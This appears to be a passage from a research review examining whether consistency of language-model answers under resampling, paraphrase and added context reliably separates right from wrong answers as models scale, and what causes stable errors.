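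Wu and colleagues conclude that C3 becomes more informative as Llama and Mistral models grow. Their figures for Llama support this on four of six benchmarks. On the other two, C3's AUROC falls between the smallest and largest models, from 0.94 to 0.67 on SimpleQA and from 0.85 to 0.81 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The paraphrase scores for SimpleQA, HumanEval and SVAMP (a set of arithmetic word problems) do not appear to have been measured separately from the resampling scores. On SVAMP, the paraphrase AUROC is exactly 0.020 below the resampling AUROC for all 16 models. On the other two benchmarks, the gap differs between models, but for any one model it is the same size, to within rounding, on all four reported measures. Independent tests would almost never produce such uniform gaps. The average paraphrase AUROC of 0.77 on SimpleQA, quoted in the first section, is therefore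 weak evidence about paraphrasing, and so are the small gaps between the two tests on these three benchmarks.

The resampling scores do not have this problem, and on SimpleQA they fall as the models get larger in four of the five families. Across the three GPT-4.1 models, AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.76. It falls from 0.79 to 0.68 for Gemma, from 0.87 to 0.84 for Gemini and, unevenly, from 0.80 to 0.64 for Llama, while Mistral's stays level. The smallest models get few of the 200 questions right, so any one of these falls could be chance. But C3 also falls by at least 0.07 in the Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 families.

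### Greater agreement without greater accuracy

Ding found the clearest falls in discrimination on hard questions. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who collected 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant compared two models, or two ways of prompting one model, drawing 50 answers to every question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a school mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

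| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Mean agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano, mini | GPQA | 40%, 51% | 0.76, 0.83 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| nano, mini | AIME | 23%, 32% | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| mini, GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 52%, 48% | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.35, 0.20 |
| mini, GPT-4.1 | AIME | 24%, 17% | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.31 |

The correlation rises from nano to mini and falls from mini to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is larger than mini but was no more accurate on either benchmark, though it was more consistent on GPQA. The falls are therefore good evidence that the signal weakens when a model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate, but they don't show much about what happens when a model gets better at a task.

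On 77 per cent of the GPQA questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Mini reached that level on 62 per cent of questions, with 36 per cent wrong. Combined with the models' accuracies, these figures imply that GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 83 per cent of the questions it got right (s1 = 0.83) and 71 per cent of those it got wrong (s0 = 0.71), compared with 76 and 47 per cent for mini. The AUROC of the flag fell from 0.65 for mini to 0.56 for GPT-4.1 because high agreement was only slightly more common among right answers but far more common among wrong ones. The same calculation for nano and mini gives 0.60 and 0.58, so whether discrimination rises between those two on GPQA depends on the measure.

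Ding attributes the fall to agreement scores bunching at the top of the scale. This may explain GPQA, but not AIME, where mean agreement was the same for both models. Part of the AIME fall comes from the measure, since a rank correlation shrinks when right answers are rare, even if the ranking is equally good. With no tied scores, the relation is

AUROC = 0.5 + r / √(12p(1 − p)),

where r is the rank correlation and p is the share of questions answered correctly. On AIME this gives about 0.85 for mini and 0.74 for GPT-4.1, so the ranking itself also got worse.

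The participants wrote their own prompts, so some of the results are relevant to rewording. Ding counted the GPQA questions that a model got confidently wrong (at least 80 per cent agreement and no more than 30 per cent of samples correct) for every participant who tried them. The share was 9 per cent for nano, about 15 per cent for mini and 28 per cent for GPT-4.1. The instructions varied, not the questions, and an average of only 2.5 participants tried each question with each model. Still, many of GPT-4.1's errors persisted when the prompt changed.

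Nobody recorded which versions of the models the participants used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with fixed versions, and both models got 48 per cent right. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement and a lower correlation than the other model (0.35 against 0.41), but chance could easily explain the difference in correlation.

A check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, found correlations of 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. Opus gave the most consistent answers but was right on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 63 per cent for Sonnet. The correlation again fell without a gain in accuracy, this time from Sonnet to Opus, though the uncertainty ranges for these two models overlap.

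### A fall despite a large gain in accuracy

Pinhanez and colleagues asked models each question of MMLU-Redux, a re-checked selection from MMLU, ten times and counted an answer as stable if at least nine of the ten matched. They report the share of questions in each combination of stable or unstable and right or wrong, from which s1, s0 and AUROC can be calculated. The table compares the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.3 70B, which is clearly better at the task.

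| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | s1 | s0 | AUROC | Share accepted | Accepted answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.3 | 65% | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 79% | 73% |
| 8B | 0.7 | 63% | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 62% | 80% |
| 8B | 1.0 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 50% | 86% |
| 70B | 0.3 | 81% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 98% | 81% |
| 70B | 0.7 | 81% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 96% | 82% |
| 70B | 1.0 | 81% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 94% | 83% |

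The larger model is 16 to 19 points more accurate, but its agreement discriminates worse at every temperature because it repeats 80 to 95 per cent of its errors. At a temperature of 1.0, the smaller model's accepted answers are more accurate than the larger model's, though it accepts only half of the questions, probably the easier ones. Agreement also discriminates poorly for two other models of similar size to the 70B, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.55 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5 72B, depending on the temperature.

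Wrong answer keys could explain only a little of this. If 6.5 per cent of the keys were wrong, the earlier estimate for MMLU, and the 70B model answered all of those questions correctly and stably, correcting the keys would raise its AUROC at a temperature of 0.7 from 0.54 to 0.57.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The two Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. The researchers did not shuffle the answer options or reword the questions, and either change might have exposed some of the repeated errors.

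### Size and reasoning in newer models

Althoubi tested two sizes of each of three model families on GPQA, with eight samples per question. AUROC rose with size in every pair.

| Models | Accuracy | AUROC | Guessing ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 32B, with reasoning | 62.9%, 69.5% | 0.742, 0.773 | 0.902, 0.927 |
| Qwen3 8B, 32B, without reasoning | 50.8%, 57.4% | 0.735, 0.772 | 0.838, 0.876 |
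| Olmo-3-Think 7B, 32B | 55.0%, 61.3% | 0.745, 0.800 | 0.863, 0.895 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27B | 38.6%, 48.1% | 0.605, 0.668 | 0.735, 0.820 |

The last column is a limit that Althoubi derives for multiple-choice tests. Some right answers are lucky guesses, and no signal taken from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. The best possible AUROC is then

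K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a.

The first term covers right answers that come from the model's knowledge, which a perfect signal would rank above every error. The second covers lucky guesses, which get half credit. By this estimate, Gemma 3 12B answers about 18 per cent of the questions from knowledge, and more than half of its right answers are lucky guesses.

As accuracy rises, lucky guesses make up a smaller share of right answers, so the ceiling rises. In these four pairs, the ceiling rises by 0.025 to 0.085 and AUROC by 0.031 to 0.063. Much of the improvement in AUROC with model size could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses.

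Althoubi also switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, reasoning raised accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent but lowered AUROC, from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B. On the four other benchmarks combined, AUROC fell more, by about 0.06. On GPQA alone, reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points and left AUROC almost unchanged.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports a similar result for gpt-oss-20b. With the same total budget of text, agreement between resampled answers separated right from wrong much less well when the model reasoned at length than when it answered briefly, in mathematics, physics and psychology. Averaged over three reasoning models, eight samples gave an AUROC of 0.90 on AIME, 0.75 on GPQA and 0.71 on GSM8K. The signal was weakest on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark and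 by far the easiest of the three. However, AIME has only 60 problems, and errors in the answer keys would lower the GSM8K figure most.

Studies of other uncertainty signals suggest that agreement between answers depends less on model size than some other signals do. In *SELFDOUBT (2026)*, AUROC generally improved from Qwen3-4B to gpt-oss-120b, but less steadily for semantic entropy than for the other methods. *Mind the Gap (2025)* found the same on clinical questions, where semantic entropy worked well even for a model with 3 billion parameters. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* tested twelve models that also process images and reports AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.75, averaged over three methods, with little effect of size or generation.

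*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models (2026)* checked answers from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model against three further samples. The AUROC was 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Nine and eight errors are too few to compare the models with each other or with weaker ones.

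### Why the results disagree

The form of the question accounts for part of the disagreement. On a multiple-choice test, a weak model's right answers are mostly luck, so discrimination starts low and can rise as the model learns. When a weak model guesses at an obscure date or name, it is rarely right by luck, and its wrong guesses tend to vary. Its few right answers are more consistent, so discrimination starts high. The smallest Llama model had a resampling AUROC of 0.54 on the statistics questions and 0.80 on SimpleQA. A larger model that has half-learned many facts may repeat the same wrong answers more often, which would explain the fall on SimpleQA. FActScore does not fit this explanation, because it is open-ended and AUROC still rises in most families. But it scores whole biographies, which a model can get partly right.

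Differences in accuracy explain most of the conflicting results on GPQA. In five comparisons (GPT-4.1 nano with mini, and Althoubi's four pairs), the stronger model was more accurate and its agreement tracked correctness better. In Ding's other two comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet with Opus, the model with higher agreement was slightly less accurate, and the correlation between agreement and correctness fell. But on MMLU-Redux, discrimination fell despite a large gain in accuracy, so the GPQA pattern does not hold generally.

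Temperature matters because models differ in how sharply they favour one answer. Llama 3 8B has a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The percentages that Pinhanez and colleagues report imply an s1 of 0.70, an s0 of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.72 for the base version at a temperature of 0.3. At the same temperature, the tuned version repeats 61 per cent of its errors and has an AUROC of 0.64, but at 1.0 its figures are close to the base version's at 0.3. A test at a single temperature can therefore make a model look worse at discrimination when its answers are only less random. Raising the temperature also recovers some of the 70B model's signal, but at 1.0 that model still repeats four fifths of its errors.

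The choice between paraphrasing and resampling seems to matter less for the direction of change. Wu and colleagues appear to have measured the two separately on three benchmarks, which give 14 comparisons between the smallest and largest model of a family. Paraphrase and resampling AUROC moved in the same direction in all 14. The resampling results on GPQA and MMLU-Redux are therefore a reasonable guide to what paraphrasing would show, although nobody has checked this on those two benchmarks.

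Pooling several benchmarks into one AUROC can also create a trend. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones right, and answers 90 per cent of the easy questions and 10 per cent of the hard ones stably. Suppose also that right and wrong answers are equally stable within each set, so AUROC is 0.5 in both. If the sets are the same size, the pooled AUROC is 0.82, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. If a stronger model gets 90 per cent of the hard questions right too, and answers 90 per cent of them stably, the pooled AUROC drops to 0.5, although stability never separated right from wrong answers within either set. This may have enlarged the effect of reasoning in Althoubi's combined results, since Qwen3 mostly failed the competition problems without reasoning and mostly solved them with it.

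### A rise followed by a fall

Discrimination may first rise and then fall as a family of models masters a fixed task, which would reconcile many of these results. Under this hypothesis, right answers are luck at the start and no more stable than wrong ones. As the models learn, the answers they know become stable while the rest are still guesses. Near mastery, most of the remaining errors are stable too, so AUROC falls as it did in the invented example.

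The MMLU-Redux results allow a rough test, because models of very different accuracy answered the same questions. The table gives the AUROC of the stable/unstable flag at a temperature of 0.7. Granite is IBM's family of open models. The table omits one Granite model because its published figures are identical to another model's.

| Accuracy | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | Granite 3.1 2B base | 0.56 |
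| 48–54% | DeepSeek 7B, Llama 3 8B base, two Granite 8B base models | 0.65–0.68 |
| 62–63% | Llama 3 8B instruct, two Granite 8B instruct models | 0.71–0.72 |
| 69% | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 |
| 81% | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 |
| 83% | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.62 |

AUROC rises with accuracy until accuracy reaches about 63 per cent, and is lower for all three models that are more accurate than that. The same broad pattern appears at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

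Pinhanez and colleagues tested only small models on MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions, and their results show the first half of the curve, where discrimination rises with accuracy. At a temperature of 0.7, eight models got a third or fewer of the questions right, and seven of them had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.44, so their stable answers were wrong more often than their unstable ones. The three models with more than 55 per cent accuracy had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59. The scoring makes the low AUROCs somewhat too low, because the researchers counted an unstable answer as right if the correct option tied for most common.

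This is suggestive, but the curve combines models from different families. All the models on its falling side are much larger than those on its rising side and give less varied answers at any temperature. The rule that nine of ten answers must match also favours models in the middle of the range, because weak base models rarely meet it even on questions they can answer correctly, while the largest models nearly always meet it.

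Within a single family, the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues tested five sizes of Llama. On CommonsenseQA, discrimination only rises with size. On SVAMP, resampling AUROC shows no sign of a fall. It goes from 0.86 for the smallest model to 0.95 for the largest, which probably solves almost nine in ten of the problems. On SimpleQA, it peaks at 0.96 for the 3B model and drops to 0.64 for the 405B, which probably still gets most of the questions wrong. If the hypothesis is right, the turning point comes at very different accuracies on different tasks, and a supervisor could not tell from a model's accuracy alone which side of it the model is on.

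No dataset yet covers one model family from near-guessing to near-perfect accuracy on the same questions. Wu and colleagues do not report each model's accuracy alongside its AUROC, and Althoubi includes only two sizes per family. Discrimination is hardest to measure near perfect accuracy, because errors are rare there and mistakes in the answer key would create a false fall where the hypothesis predicts a real one. A test would also need s1 and s0 under paraphrase at each stage, to show whether a fall comes from new stable errors or from the loss of unstable ones. Researchers could use Olmo 3 to follow one model as it learns, because its developers have published versions saved during training.

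## Why would a stronger model repeat the same wrong answer?

Researchers have proposed several causes of stable errors but have tested only some of them. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, and leave both to future experiments. Ding suspects the later stages of training but does not identify the cause. The cause matters for future models because developers could undo a side effect of a training method, but a falsehood repeated in the training text may persist however large the model becomes.

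### False beliefs learned from data

Language models learn from some text that is false or misleading. Suppose the training text has many passages that treat Sydney as Australia's capital and a few that name Canberra. A weak model may link different wordings of the question to different passages, and answer Sydney to one and Canberra to another. A stronger model treats these wordings as the same question and gives whichever answer it has learned best. If that is Sydney, the stronger model repeats an error on every wording that the weak model made only on some. If most of the passages had named Canberra, the same improvement would have removed the error.

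If this explanation is right, stable errors should cluster on subjects where the training text is mostly wrong, and larger models should keep making them until developers correct the data. The early TruthfulQA results, in which larger models were more stable but no more accurate, fit this prediction. But none of the studies described so far traced a model's stable errors to statements in its training text. Llama 3.1 70B also consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors, which suggests that misconceptions common to many models are not the main source of these errors.

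A model may also lack the fact and give a plausible name instead. Huang and colleagues took 500 wrong answers from each of two small models, all with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and checked where the model ranked the start of the correct answer. The median rank was fifth or sixth on general trivia, but 16th for one model and 42nd for the other on more obscure facts. The low ranks on obscure facts suggest missing knowledge, though a firmly learned falsehood could also produce them.

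### Post-training that concentrates probability

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. This post-training can concentrate the model's probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the usual reference for this effect, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper also notes that one likely reason is that training for high scores encourages guessing, because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

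Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing each base model with its post-trained version on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 95 per cent were 10 to 35 times as common in the post-trained versions. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, but either way the total number of errors changed far too little to explain this increase.

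They also followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through successive stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two responses. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could verify. In the table, an answer is confident if its probability was at least 95 per cent.

| Stage | Confident and right, share of questions | Confident and wrong, share of questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
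|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Post-training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers, but confident errors increased faster. The base model made few confident errors, which is evidence that most were not already firmly learned in the original training.

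Preference training can have this effect because of how developers usually calculate the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let m be the margin by which training has raised the preferred response over the rejected one. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The slope of the training loss is −1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. It shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin even when the model has no knowledge to support either response. Huang and colleagues tested a cap on the margin. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap, compared with 2,409 under the standard method, and its accuracy was 47.6 per cent rather than 43.8. Only the training method differed, so this is good evidence that the cap caused the improvement. On Qwen3-8B, however, the standard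 method did not inflate the margin, and the cap made little difference.

Some of the rise comes from the chat format. Mistral-7B's base version made 63 confident errors in this test, while the tuned version made 1,630 in its chat format and 864 without it. By this calculation, changes to the model itself account for about half of the rise for Mistral-7B, about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the rise to the models' weights. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports them in part, since it found that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models whatever the chat format.

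### From concentrated probability to stable errors

A model can start repeating a wrong answer without gaining any new false belief, because its probability has become more concentrated on the answer it already preferred. Suppose a model prefers its top answer to one rival by 9 to 1 when the top answer is right, and by 3 to 1 when it is wrong. Four random samples will all give the top answer 66 per cent of the time in the first case and 32 per cent in the second, so labelling answers stable or unstable separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.67. If post-training cubes these odds, to 729 to 1 and 27 to 1, the percentages rise to 99 and 86, and AUROC falls to 0.56. The model's top answers are the same as before, and its probabilities still rank the right ones higher, but four samples now usually agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

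Huang and colleagues report a similar fall for semantic entropy, from an AUROC of 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. The figure for tuned models is close to their results for resampling agreement on confident answers alone (0.52 to 0.54), so the fall may be partly due to which answers they tested.

This arithmetic applies to resampling but not directly to paraphrasing. With randomness switched off, a model always gives its most likely answer, and cubing the odds doesn't change which answer that is. Post-training would make an error stable under rewording only if it also made the same wrong answer the most likely one for every wording. Huang and colleagues did not test this, so the evidence that post-training causes paraphrase-stable errors is indirect.

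Other studies confirm that probability becomes more concentrated but disagree about how much harm this does. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the spread of a small model's first-word probabilities fell steadily during reinforcement learning. But Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the effect of training on how useful confidence was depended on when they measured it. They gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct different kinds of further training and tested them on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it began reasoning predicted which problems it would solve less well than guessing (AUROC 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original). Its confidence while writing a solution was more useful. A majority vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8 per cent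 of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a vote among all of them. For the copy given supervised fine-tuning, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent.

The damage may also be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested further training on Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 0.03. More reinforcement learning produced scores with an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.14.

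If post-training is the main cause, stable errors should depend more on the training method than on model size, and developers should be able to reduce them. The share of errors that are stable would then rise little or not at all as base models get larger. Tan's counts cannot be used to test this because they come from instruction-tuned models.

### The same faulty method each time

A model may also repeat a wrong answer because it applies the same faulty rule on every attempt. GPT-5.6-Sol's repeated mistake with the symmetry factors, described earlier, looks like an example, since arithmetic slips would probably have produced a different number each time. As models make fewer slips, faulty rules could account for a larger share of the remaining errors. These errors would recur across related problems, and rewording a question would expose them only if it led the model to use another method.

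The evidence for this explanation is mostly individual cases. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, looked for a general pattern in sets of samples whose most common answer was wrong. They asked whether the samples agreed more than they would if the model had a fixed probability of giving each answer to a question. For example, if a model has an 80 per cent chance of giving one wrong answer, about 40 of 50 independent samples will give that answer.

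For the GPT-4.1 family, the analysis used the samples that Ding's participants had collected. It estimated the model's leaning on each question from other participants' samples, then simulated independent answers with that leaning. The simulated agreement was 81 to 93 per cent of the real agreement on GPQA, and 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. The gap on AIME disappeared when the simulation let the leaning vary between sets of samples, which may have happened in practice because the participants wrote their own prompts. In a separate test of five open models, a fixed leaning reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

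Wrong answers therefore match largely because the model is biased towards the same wrong answer on each attempt. This bias could come from a false belief, a faulty method or a tendency to pick the option in a particular position, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues do not claim to know which.

### Repeated answers that are not settled

A model can repeat a wrong answer partway through its reasoning and later correct it. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied a way to save computation by interrupting a model's reasoning at intervals, prompting it for its current answer, and stopping once several answers in a row agree. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row but reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to continue.

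Two annotators classified 134 cases in which the program had stopped on an agreed but wrong answer:

| Type of answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model had settled on the wrong answer | 33 | 24.6% |
| The model had not yet converged on an answer | 76 | 56.7% |
| The format of the request had produced the answer | 25 | 18.7% |

All 134 cases came from a single run of one 7-billion-parameter model on one mathematics benchmark, with its reasoning limited to 3,072 tokens (pieces of text). The repeated answers came from successive points in one chain of reasoning, whereas resampling starts a new chain each time. The percentages therefore do not show how many stable errors in finished answers are settled beliefs.

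Mo and colleagues ran a wider test, with two models and three benchmarks, which did show that rewording could expose unsettled answers. They asked for the model's current answer in two different ways at the same point in its reasoning. The two answers differed 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but 16 per cent in the final third. Errors from unsettled answers should become rarer if models have enough time to finish reasoning, but they could remain common in systems that cut reasoning short to save money.

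### Training a model to ignore wording

Developers can also train for stability directly. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, built a set of multiple-choice questions for this purpose from four existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question once, and Llama 3.1 8B then answered all three wordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for just one or two of the three wordings. This left 3,134 general-knowledge and 7,140 mathematics questions.

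Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, starts with a model's accuracy on each of a question's three wordings. It takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages this over all questions, and converts the average with the formula

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

An average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and the score rises by one point each time the deviation halves. The score cannot distinguish stable right answers from stable wrong ones, because a model that gets every wording wrong has a deviation of zero. In mathematics, the original Mistral 7B scored higher for consistency than Llama 3.1 8B (2.73 against 1.92), although it was right only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Llama.

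Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it, and check that the paraphrase led to the same option.

| Model | Subject | Accuracy before and after | XParaCon before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1%, 79.8% | 2.19, 2.63 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7%, 73.5% | 2.66, 2.85 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2%, 82.1% | 2.85, 2.92 |
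| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8%, 68.5% | 1.92, 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4%, 40.5% | 2.73, 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.49, 4.86 |

Choi concludes that the training brought small models close to the consistency of much larger ones. On general knowledge, the trained Llama 8B closed about half the gap in average deviation to the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 3.22. Some of this gain may come from Choi's choice of questions on which the original Llama 8B was inconsistent, since almost any change to that model would tend to make it look more consistent on them.

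Consistency and accuracy usually rose together, but in mathematics Llama became more consistent while its accuracy fell by 5.3 points, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Training for stability can therefore make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A developer without an answer key can reward a model for giving consistent answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B produce 32 solutions to each math problem and rewarded every solution that matched the most common answer.

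On two of three training sets, a model trained with this method did about as well on new problems as one trained with correct answers. On the third, a larger and harder set called DAPO, its accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while agreement between its solutions jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for other problems.

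Agreement can stop indicating correctness well before such a collapse. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions. The model gives the right answer in 60 per cent of samples on those 70 questions and in 20 per cent on the other 30, so a single sample is right 48 per cent of the time. If training makes the model always give its original majority answer, accuracy rises to 70 per cent. But the 30 wrong answers are now as stable as the 70 right ones, so agreement has an AUROC of 0.5. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

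Shafayat and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained the model on the 30 problems of a test set without using the answers. Accuracy improved a little, but for nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer each time. A model's guesses normally vary, which helps a supervisor find its errors. Training on agreement can make the model more accurate while removing that signal, because it teaches the model to repeat its guesses.

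Rewarding the majority answer can teach the model something true, because that answer is often right. Shafayat and colleagues also found ways to delay or prevent the collapse. They stopped training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, took the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. These measures protect accuracy, but they don't necessarily preserve the difference in stability between right and wrong answers. For example, a model trained on the majority answers of a fixed earlier version would still learn the wrong ones.

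*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Co-Rewarding, which extends the reward for agreement from repeated samples to questions with related meanings. This is close to rewarding paraphrase stability itself. Choi and Shafayat's team trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results do not show how much this kind of training contributes to stable errors in leading models. If developers come to rely on it for problems without answer keys, stable errors should become more common on those problems, where supervisors most need another way to find them.

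## What can tell a stable right answer from a stable wrong one?

When a model gives the same answer to every rewording of a question, a supervisor checking whether that answer is right has to change more than the wording, use another model, or ask the original model for a confidence estimate.

Which of these checks helps may depend on why the error is stable. If post-training has made a model repeat a guess, changing the context might change the answer, or the model might report low confidence in it. If the model learned a common falsehood from its training text, the answer would probably stay the same when the context changes, and other models may have learned it too.

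Most studies of these remedies calculate AUROC over a model's stable and unstable answers together, so a remedy can score well just by ranking the unstable answers better. Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they also tested detectors on sets in which every error was stable.

### Adding neutral context

To calculate C3, Wu and colleagues started the prompt with a sentence on the same topic as the question that didn't hint at the answer or merely restate the question. For example, before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."

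They draw 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measure the distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

C3 = 1 − distance.

Suppose a model is asked the plain question 30 times and answers Canberra 27 times and Sydney three times. With the extra sentences added, it gives each answer 15 times. That is a shift of 12 answers out of 30, so on the simplest measure of distance C3 is 1 − 12/30, or 0.60. Wu and colleagues mainly used a more general measure that can also compare free-form text, but found that a simpler one preserved most of the signal.

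The table gives the average AUROC over 16 models. In the last column, the models stated their own confidence.

| Benchmark | Paraphrase stability | Resampling agreement | C3 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
| FActScore | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
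| School statistics | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

C3 has the highest average on every benchmark. It beats resampling by 0.015 to 0.079, with a mean lead of about 0.04. The comparison with resampling is more reliable than the one with paraphrasing, because some of the paraphrase scores do not look like separate measurements.

Resampling's small lead over paraphrasing is surprising because rewording should be the harder test. Wu and colleagues attribute it to paraphrases that change the question's meaning. C3 avoids this problem by keeping the original question word for word.

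C3 clearly misses some stable errors, though these averages don't show how many it catches. Wu and colleagues sorted the benchmark questions by how well the 16 models did on them and how much the answers changed with the context. On the group they call "biased", models tend to give wrong answers that hardly change. The school statistics questions include a large cluster of these, and C3 is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on that subject.

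C3 can also give guesswork a high score, because it measures how far answers shift, not how much they agree. A model that guesses evenly among four options both with and without the extra sentence would show little shift.

### When context misleads

Stronger pressure can make a model abandon right answers too, so it is not always more informative. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. In one case, the model dropped a correct name after reading that several other AI agents favoured a different one. A supervisor who used such prompts as a stability test would reject most of these right answers.

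Xu and colleagues also asked about related facts, reasoning that a model that knows a person or event well should get the surrounding facts right too. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for about eight related questions. Among questions that Qwen3-30B had always answered correctly, pressure from other agents lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the 35 per cent with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 per cent with the lowest.

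The score therefore predicts how well a right answer resists pressure. Calculating it requires an answer key for the related questions, and the test included no stable errors. It might still be useful where a supervisor can check the surrounding facts but not the main one.

### Changing the format of the data

Reformatting a table cannot change the meaning of a question about it. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) gave models the same table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV), with the temperature at zero. It scored each question by the share of the four answers that matched the most common one.

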